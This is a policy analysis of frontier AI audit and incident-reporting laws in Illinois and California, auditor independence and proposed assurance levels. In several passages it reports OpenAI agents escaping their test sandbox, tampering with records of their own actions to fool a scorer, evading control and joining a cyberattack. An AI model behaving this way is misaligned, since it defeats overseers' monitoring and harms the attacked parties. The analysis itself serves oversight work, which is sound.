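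Section 17 gives some support to the wider reading. It lets developers follow a federal standard in place of the Act only if that standard requires audits of incident reporting "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in Illinois. This condition makes little sense if Illinois requires no such audit. But a passing phrase in section 17 probably can't override the plain words of section 10.

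An audit could still cover a concealed incident indirectly. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and section 10 requires the developer to comply with its framework. If the developer promises in its framework to report incidents promptly to the state, hiding one breaks that promise and falls within the audit's scope. A developer could avoid this by leaving the promise out.

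The same weakness affects the rest of the framework. The developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but it sets those thresholds itself. Like Facebook under its 2012 privacy order, it writes many of the criteria for its own assessment. If the framework is weak, an auditor could still truthfully report that the developer had fully complied with it.

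The ban on false statements applies regardless of the framework's quality. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban applies wherever the statement appears, whether in a formal report, in a blog post or on a launch page. It does not cover claims unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as Pieces Technologies' error rate or OpenAI's score on puzzle games.

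A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. In the earlier example, the developer reported 11 successes on a weapons test when its logs showed 15. If an analyst copied the number wrongly, the developer may have acted in good faith, but publishing such an important figure without checking it against the logs was hardly reasonable. The statement would be exempt if the developer had tested the model with the best methods known at the time and somebody later found a better one. Repeating the statement after learning of the new method would be harder to defend.

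Like most of the Act, the ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin. Because the Act sets no deadline for completing an audit, the first public report may not appear until 2029.

### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, the first phrase usually means the accounting profession's rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover how to confirm a bank balance but not how to check a weapons test. An auditor who followed them literally would also apply financial materiality, which the Act's definition of catastrophic risk avoids.

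The profession's attestation standards, which PwC used at Facebook, would fit better because they allow an accountant to test claims about subjects other than financial statements. But they require suitable criteria to measure those claims against. Section 10 supplies some, such as the 30-day deadline for a developer to publish a material change to its framework, but none for judging whether safeguards are adequate. The Act also does not say whether the auditor must provide reasonable or limited assurance, or whether the auditor must repeat any of the developer's tests.

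The European Commission wrote a detailed regulation to settle such questions for platform audits, but two auditors of X still worked to different standards. The Illinois Act doesn't require any agency to write equivalent rules, so the first few auditors will largely decide what the phrase means.

### From the auditor to the state

Suppose that on 1 March an auditor finds that a developer left a failed weapons test out of its published summary. The auditor completes the audit and delivers the report to the developer on 1 September. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The state might not learn of the finding until 1 October, seven months after the auditor did, and the model may have been on sale throughout.

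The state might not learn of it even then. The developer makes the redactions and may justify them by trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or a legal requirement. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A passage explaining how to get weapons instructions out of a model should not be published, but officials receive the same redacted copy as the public, so the developer could withhold some of the most dangerous findings from the people best placed to act on them.

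The law's text does not support the claim in National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that developers must share full audit reports with the state. When officials ask for access, the developer may give them the report "with redactions", and DLA Piper found no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to the full version. Legislators exempted any full reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so they did expect officials to obtain some. The Attorney General might get one through an investigation, but would first need a reason to open it.

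The Act does not require the auditor to alert the state or the developer's board before finishing the report. Section 10(d) does not give the auditor permission to do so either, and it allows the developer to impose confidentiality. Section 15 requires the state to set up a channel through which developers or members of the public can report critical safety incidents, and an auditor could presumably use it as a member of the public. But a false safety statement is not such an incident, and the state is required to review only the reports that come from developers. The Act also does not release the auditor from a confidentiality agreement.

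The whistleblower section protects "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition is not expressly limited to the developer's employees, so an audit firm's staff could claim to qualify. That claim looks weak because the rest of the section concerns the developer's workplace, including the notices it must display there.

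A separate change to the state's general Whistleblower Act may help auditors more. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith, and does not expressly require the violation to be the employer's own. An audit firm therefore probably could not dismiss an employee for reporting a client. The developer could still drop the firm or sue it for breach of contract.

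The developer's own safety staff may be the best route for reporting violations to the Attorney General. A covered employee who reads the full audit report and has reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the Act can tell the Attorney General, and the developer may not forbid this by contract or punish the employee for it. But this depends on managers letting safety staff see the report.

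### The Hugging Face breach as a "critical safety incident"

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties begin when the Act takes effect in January 2027, because section 15 sets no separate start date, although National Law Review gives 2028 as the start date for incident reports.

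The Act was not in force in July 2026. If it had been, the breach would have had to fit one of four definitions:

| Type of incident | What the Act requires | The breach |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) | Unauthorised access, alteration or theft that results in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage |
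| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury as a result | OpenAI lost control, but with no known injury |
| Deception of the developer | Deceptive techniques that subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit them, and that demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) ruled out every category except deception, and doubted that the breach met all the conditions for that category. They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

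The evidence of deception is now much stronger. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and some succeeded. In every case they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. The Act does not say that the model must intend to deceive a human, though a developer could argue that cheating a scorer is not deception "against the frontier developer". However, the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and people investigating the agents would have to rely on the same records.

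The exception for tests is also disputed. It covers only a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exception too broadly when it says that California's law, which defines these incidents in the same way, expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena likewise thought the breach arguably fell outside the exception.

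The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered the breach too remote from mass injury or $1 billion in damage. But the agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both among its three kinds of conduct. The later discovery that about 700 agents had joined the attack also suggests that they could do more damage together than anyone had assumed. Someone would still have to explain how this made a disaster on the Act's scale materially more likely, and the Act gives no baseline for comparison.

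Mission Local (2026) reported that California's emergency services office had concluded that the breach "did not meet the threshold" under the state's law. An official told legislators this on 10 August, sixteen days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings. The decision would not bind Illinois, but it makes a broader reading less likely. OpenAI could reasonably have decided not to report.

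A report due within 72 hours of OpenAI linking the attack to its agents would have come too late to help Hugging Face. It would have needed to include only a date, the reasons the event qualified and a short description, far less than OpenAI eventually published.

Arnold and Llerena argue that governments need incident reports to find out whether an event signals greater danger, so developers should not have to show that it does before reporting it. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody gets hurt. This requirement would have covered the breach, and perhaps the agents' earlier escapes from their test environment.

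The audit might do more than the incident rule in a similar case after 2028. A framework must describe how the developer manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An auditor could compare that description with what staff did when they restarted a test after an escape. The auditor would probably make this comparison months later, but could recommend changes before the next escape.

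### The fines

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalties cover false statements, missing audits, unreported incidents and failure to follow the developer's own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for them, and the Act gives injured members of the public no right to sue. The penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that makes a false safety statement breaks the Act but faces no fine under that section.

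For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, a materiality threshold of 0.5% would be about $2.5 million. A first fine would fall below it and a maximum repeat fine would exceed it. Above $600 million in revenue, no single fine would reach the threshold:

$3 million ÷ 0.005 = $600 million

The fine for skipping the audit may also be too small. The brief outside review of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of model access, so a thorough yearly audit could easily cost more than $1 million. On cost alone, a developer might prefer the fine, but it would also have to consider the publicity and the chance that the Attorney General would ask why it had avoided an audit.

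### Support and opposition

The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Pritzker argued that without such rules a few companies could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported.

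OpenAI endorsed the bill and called it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country, according to Mondaq. Its support is some evidence that developers find the audits acceptable. It may also reflect how much the Act lets developers decide, including the choice of auditor, much of the framework's content and the redactions.

Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers, and they describe the Act as part of an emerging patchwork of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) warns companies to plan for differences between states in audits, whistleblower rules and the agencies in charge. But the firm finds that Illinois, California and New York have largely harmonised the core duties. The audit is the largest addition, and a developer that operates nationwide needs to hire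 only one auditor to satisfy it.

The Act lets developers avoid the patchwork of state laws by following an equivalent federal standard, provided that the standard also requires independent audits. No such standard exists yet. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress under which the federal government would license and oversee the auditors. Illinois has not arranged for anyone to do either.

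## California's rules for AI auditors and the proposal to report findings to the state

California will regulate AI auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence, reports and records. SB 813 lets the state further credential some of them as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers can still assess their own systems under both laws, although Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the public could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

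California has twice considered compulsory audits. In 2024, legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it and commissioned an expert report instead, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* (2025). An earlier version of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) would have required audits from 2030, but the bill's sponsors dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

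SB 53 took effect in January 2026 without requiring audits. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and government bodies verify their claims. So far, California requires the developers' frameworks but not the outside verification.

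### AB 1405: who may audit, and who gets the report

In the text of CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer's controls carried out its safety framework would be a covered audit. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol probably would not count, because METR tested the model's capabilities, not OpenAI's compliance with a law. Some evaluators whose work supports developers' safety claims may therefore never have to register.

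The auditor must give the developer a signed report that sets out the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them. The report must state whether the developer followed its own safety standards and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for deficiencies. It must also state what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. If a developer withheld its evaluation logs from the auditor, a compliant report would have to disclose this.

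Under AB 1405, the auditor must give the report to the developer, but neither has to show it to the state, customers or the public. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to publish at least a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor must keep the report and the evidence for ten years. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, can investigate a complaint against an auditor and obtain the information it needs to judge the auditor's conduct. It can remove an offender from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. AB 1405 does not give the agency power to investigate a developer when an auditor finds something dangerous.

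The whistleblower rule has the same limit. Suppose an audit firm discovers that a developer concealed a failed weapons test. If the firm records this in its report, it has complied with AB 1405, and the Act does not protect an employee who tells the Attorney General about the developer, though other laws may. If the firm omits the finding, it has probably broken the rules on reports, and the employee may disclose that violation.

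An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not check its own earlier work. A firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, held a position of responsibility at the developer in the area under audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an individual may not seek such a job during the audit but could do so with no waiting period once it ends.

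Legislators also removed a rule against disclosing confidential information. Confidentiality therefore depends mainly on the auditor's contract and professional rules. Licensed accountants satisfy the Act's independence and reporting requirements if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards include the AICPA's ethics code, which generally forbids accountants to disclose client information without consent. An auditor from outside the profession could negotiate a contract that allowed it to warn the state.

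### SB 813: a credential for assessing risk

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 as a voluntary framework, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and remain free of control by the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for withdrawing the credential, for instance from an IVO that misrepresents facts in an audit report or has poor cybersecurity.

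Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any changes to its governance, funding or application. The report need not include anything the IVO found at a developer.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the law would have created a state commission, with minimum and advanced safety standards for AI. Under the final law, the agency sets criteria only for the auditors, not for the models. An independent verification organization (IVO) could therefore measure very well how much a model helps with pathogens but have no state standard for how much help is too much.

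### "Relevant to, but not conclusive of"

SB 813 may give developers a reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified in the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer shows that an IVO audited its safeguards four months earlier. Because the audit is "relevant", the court can weigh it as evidence, perhaps that the developer took reasonable care. But the audit is "not conclusive", so the developer can still lose, for example if the hospital shows that the audit covered an older version of the model or that the developer ignored the IVO's recommendations. The clause is therefore much weaker than a safe harbour, which would shield a developer from liability once it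 had met the standard.

Mondaq finds the exact meaning unclear, though it suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But the wording does not favour the developer, because an audit report that lists a deficiency is good evidence that the developer knew about it. Under AB 1405, the auditor must keep that report for ten years. A developer that expected bad findings might prefer to go to court without an audit.

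### The deadlines in the executive order

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought forward the agency's deadlines in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Date in the statute | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Registry of AI auditors opens | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

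The order sets 1 December 2027 as the date for the registry. Mondaq gives both that date and 1 May 2027, but the May date applies to the IVO criteria. The order does not change the date of the ban, so registration will be optional for auditors for 13 months.

Nobody can enforce the order against the state, and Newsom will leave office before both 2027 deadlines. If his successor, Xavier Becerra, withdrew the order, the agency would still have to meet the later dates in the statutes.

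The order also directed the agency to consult national experts and recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. The agency was to consider placing IVOs inside developers' offices, independent checks on the reports developers must file, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents.

### The November 2026 recommendations

The state released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, describes the report's main proposals, and CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, describes others.

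| Matter | Current California law | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Voluntary | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline |
| Auditors | Registration, with an optional IVO credential | A state licence that officials can revoke |
| Choice of auditor | The developer | The state should consider assigning auditors |
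| Whistleblowers at developers | Certain employees | Contractors and former employees too |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 48 hours |

The report also recommends that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown if a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system. An auditor's warning is of little use if the official who receives it cannot stop the system. The report deals only with catastrophic risk, not with harms such as discrimination or job losses, but its co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test for those harms later.

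These recommendations have no legal force. Legislators could not introduce a bill to enact them before returning to Sacramento on 7 December. Becerra promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", without mentioning licensing or assigning auditors. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

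Licensing auditors does not settle who learns of a failed test. The governor's list of main proposals does not include requiring auditors to send their findings to the state. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the unredacted audit report on request, according to the bill's text on LegiPlex. That would have closed one gap in the Illinois law, under which officials may get only the redacted copy. But the Attorney General would first have needed a reason to ask. If auditors had to send serious findings straight to the state, officials would not need a reason to ask, and the developer could not edit the findings first.

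The proposed protection for contractors might help auditors who come forward without a duty to report. SB 53 protects only certain employees, though a 2025 version of the bill also protected contractors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). An audit firm works for the developer under contract, so its staff could qualify if legislators defined "contractor" broadly enough.

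### 15 days or 48 hours

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

OpenAI's security team had a written record of the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, the 15-day rule would have required a report to California by 27 August, and a 48-hour rule would have required one by 14 August. It probably would not have counted, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The Hugging Face breach did not count either, in the view of California officials.

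The definition therefore matters more than the deadline. The executive order asked the experts to consider a range of "loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones, and the report recommends wider reporting. Someone also needs to follow up on the reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face, but that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

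### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Both laws allow developers to choose and pay their auditors. SB 813 permits payment at "reasonable market rates" if it does not depend on the result, and under AB 1405 reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict of interest.

Evaluators have said this dependence affects them. In October, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want developers to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

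Neither of them cited a case of an evaluator softening a finding, and Bauer-Kahan was repeating what others had told her. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach provided more direct evidence when they acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers had affected some of their judgement calls.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares AI audits with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

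A fund would address auditors' fear of losing a fee, but they could still worry about losing access, as the Hugging Face reviewers did even though they took no fee. State assignment could address both problems if developers had to admit whichever auditor officials sent. Officials would need to know enough to match auditors to models, because a poorly matched auditor could be independent and still miss the danger.

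In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter proposing changes that developers could make without a new law. They asked developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff. If several groups tested the same model, a developer would gain less by excluding a group that reported a problem.

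The November report proposes a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors, to fund a public computing project called CalCompute. This could work against better audits. While audits are voluntary, the surcharge would discourage them, and if they became compulsory, it would give developers another reason to choose a cheap one.

### Fragmentation, confidentiality and minimal compliance

The laws add to what Mondaq's *AI* (2026) calls a "growing patchwork" of state obligations. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require third-party audits nationally and override state laws on AI development for three years. National rules would be simpler for developers, and Newsom has called for them. California responds that Congress has not acted and that the state's experience may help Congress write better rules. Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has already inspired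 similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Under SB 813, the agency must also avoid duplication, where practicable, by accepting audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq calls this a significant saving for companies that have already paid for rigorous audits. That saving looks doubtful because the provision applies to the section on designating IVOs, which doesn't require developers to be audited. A similar clause would be more valuable in a law that required audits, because an audit done for Illinois could then count in California.

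Confidentiality is a harder problem for any duty to give the state unredacted findings, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting incident reports, summaries of risk assessments and employees' reports from public records requests, and a new law could do the same for audit findings. An exemption would not stop a hacker, though, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into one government portal. Developers could keep the most dangerous passages on their premises and let officials read them there.

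Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that developers will stage voluntary tests to reassure the public without really looking for problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

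Both could be right, because a developer that wanted to learn from an audit might cooperate less once it was required, while one that would otherwise have had no audit would have to allow at least a basic one. The value of that basic audit would depend on the state's standards, and AB 1405 calls for auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. But under AB 1405 the developer may be the only one to receive the report, and it can use its contract with the auditor to prevent the report from being shared.

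## AI Assurance Levels and evaluators inside the labs

Neither Illinois nor California law specifies how deeply an auditor must look before concluding that a developer kept its safety commitments. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues had already proposed a scale for this, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that could gain from a larger market for audits. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to bring outside evaluators into their offices, on terms that each company helped to write.

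### Auditing the company as well as its products

In the proposal, an auditor verifies a developer's safety claims and judges the developer's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an auditor can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the danger. In the Hugging Face breach, an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and an audit limited to released products would not have covered it.

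A sound finding can also mislead in other ways. A week after the audit, the developer may loosen a safety filter or give the model a new tool. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may carry them out as an agent, one harmless-looking step at a time. The developer may guard its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

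Auditors would therefore look at models and the systems around them, governance, and computing hardware. They would include hardware because records of who used which chips can reveal a training run that the developer never mentioned.

### The four levels

An auditor at a higher level gets more access and takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access and evidence | What the auditor takes on trust | Conclusion it can support |
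|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the developer says about itself | The auditor found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability in the system tested |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; unredacted safety documents; interviews across departments; repeats of some of the developer's tests | The samples are representative and the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its release rules for this model |
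| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, staff and decisions; continuous monitoring; detailed records of computing use | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The developer made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware itself; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Nothing about the developer's honesty, only that nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks | The developer kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat |

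Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

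They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

The names of the lower levels come from accounting. AAL-1 is "limited assurance", and the paper's glossary equates AAL-2 with reasonable assurance. The paper concedes that in some other fields an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit. But an auditor can show that a developer's argument is weak without deep access and without catching the developer in a lie. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in a risk report by Anthropic and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and level of detail of its questions.

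### Two audits of one claim about biological weapons

Suppose a developer claims that its model "does not meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon", based on a trial with 80 people who have no laboratory training. Asking them to make a weapon would be unsafe, so they attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. The developer defines "meaningful" help in its safety framework as an increase of at least 10 percentage points in the success rate.

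The developer reports that 8 of the 40 people with the model succeeded (20%), compared with 6 of the 40 without it (15%). The difference is 5 percentage points, so the developer says the claim holds.

An AAL-1 auditor has a few weeks to test the model. The auditor switches off the safety filters, asks a private set of questions about the steps a novice would find hardest, and has biologists grade the answers. If the answers would get a novice past those steps, the auditor has strong evidence against the claim. Otherwise, the auditor can report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that this version reliably gives such help.

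That falls well short of confirming the claim. The auditor has seen only the developer's summary of the trial and cannot tell whether the figures are right. A more skilful tester might get better answers out of the model. The developer may also have another version, perhaps one for a government customer, that the auditor never saw.

An AAL-2 auditor can sample the trial's records, question the staff who ran it, and check that the model in the trial is the one on sale. Suppose the records show that 45 people started with the model and that staff excluded five for breaking the rules, four of whom had succeeded. With all five included, the success rate is 12 out of 45, or about 27%, and the difference grows to almost 12 points. The claim then fails by the developer's own definition, unless the exclusions were justified. The auditor would want to check whether staff wrote the exclusion rules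 before they knew the results.

Now suppose that the records are clean and the original figures are right. Even then, the auditor could not endorse the claim, because the trial was too small. The 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.17

The model's true effect on the success rate could be anywhere from a 12-point fall to a 22-point rise. The auditor can say that the developer reported the trial accurately, but not that the model raises the success rate by less than 10 points. If the success rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 440 people in each group to rule out a 10-point rise.

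The AAL-2 auditor could also miss a second trial with worse results if the sample left out its records. An AAL-3 auditor, who can examine any system and question all the relevant staff, would be much more likely to find it. An auditor at any level can point out the gap between a test on a harmless task and a claim about a real weapon, but only a better experiment can narrow it.

### Who hears about a grave finding

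Suppose customers are already using the model when the AAL-2 auditor concludes that staff excluded the four successes to get under the limit. Under the proposal, the developer may correct factual errors and respond to the draft findings before the auditor completes the report. It may also fix the problem before anyone publishes the results.

The full report then goes to the board, the relevant executives and, "in some cases", regulators. Other government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The developer could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about what to remove. This arrangement improves on the Illinois law, which lets the developer make redactions without the auditor's agreement.

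Brundage and colleagues also write that auditors' duties should run "centrally to AI users and the broader public" as well as to clients, but they do not turn this principle into a duty to report. They do not specify which findings must go to a regulator, which regulator, or how soon, or what an auditor should do if the board reads the report and keeps selling the model. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports, but the paper sets no deadline for this. At the two levels it recommends for the near term, an auditor could follow the proposal in full without any official learning about the four missing successes.

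The nearest thing to an escalation trigger is a certificate that would be downgraded automatically if any of the conditions behind the audit conclusion changed. Auditors would state these conditions, such as the model version and its safety settings. A public website would show each company's recent audit conclusions. Customers might then see a warning without the auditor having to disclose confidential information, but they would not learn what the danger was. The paper acknowledges that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

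### Deliberate fraud

Brundage and colleagues point out that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, citing Wirecard and Enron. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. They conclude that an audit regime must either state openly that it does not cover some kinds of deception, or invest in unusually deep access, demanding tests and strong penalties for lying.

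Stating the limit openly is honest and would stop readers from expecting too much of an AAL-1 report, but the limit excludes the false claims that are hardest to catch by other means. AAL-1 and AAL-2 are mostly suited to finding carelessness, such as a miscount of trial results, because the right numbers will still be in the developer's records, where an auditor can find them. A developer that removes successes on purpose may remove the records too.

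The paper suggests paying whistleblowers who reveal material omissions. In the invented trial, this could be more effective than extra sampling, because the person who excluded the four successes already knows about the exclusion, while an auditor would spend months looking for it.

### Internal audit

An internal auditor could reach the trial records without negotiating a contract. Gomez and colleagues propose that a chief audit executive draw up a plan for the board's approval and then review three layers of the company. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of the systems around a model cover areas such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance audits examine who can delay a release and who can override that person. They are cheaper and stay valid longer because these arrangements seldom change.

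Developers release a major model about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between yearly audits. Gomez and colleagues therefore also consider quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits, which give more current results but take up more of the safety staff's time. They favour flexible staffing, with an in-house chief and outside specialists, because in-house staff pose less risk of leaks and outsiders are more independent.

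The findings go to the board, which could stop sales within days if managers had hidden the excluded participants from it. Reporting to the board would not help if the directors had approved the exclusions. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that staying independent is hard in a fast-moving company run by its founders. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

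### METR's researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring outside evaluators into the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR researchers had started work there, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

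METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the company can still ask METR to remove information in narrow categories, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe these removals and say whether it thinks they were justified.

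Only METR has these terms so far. At the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, is in the lowest tier, so it may have less freedom than METR to publish a finding about biological weapons.

Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. METR looks more independent, since Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out owning shares in the company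 or depending on it financially.

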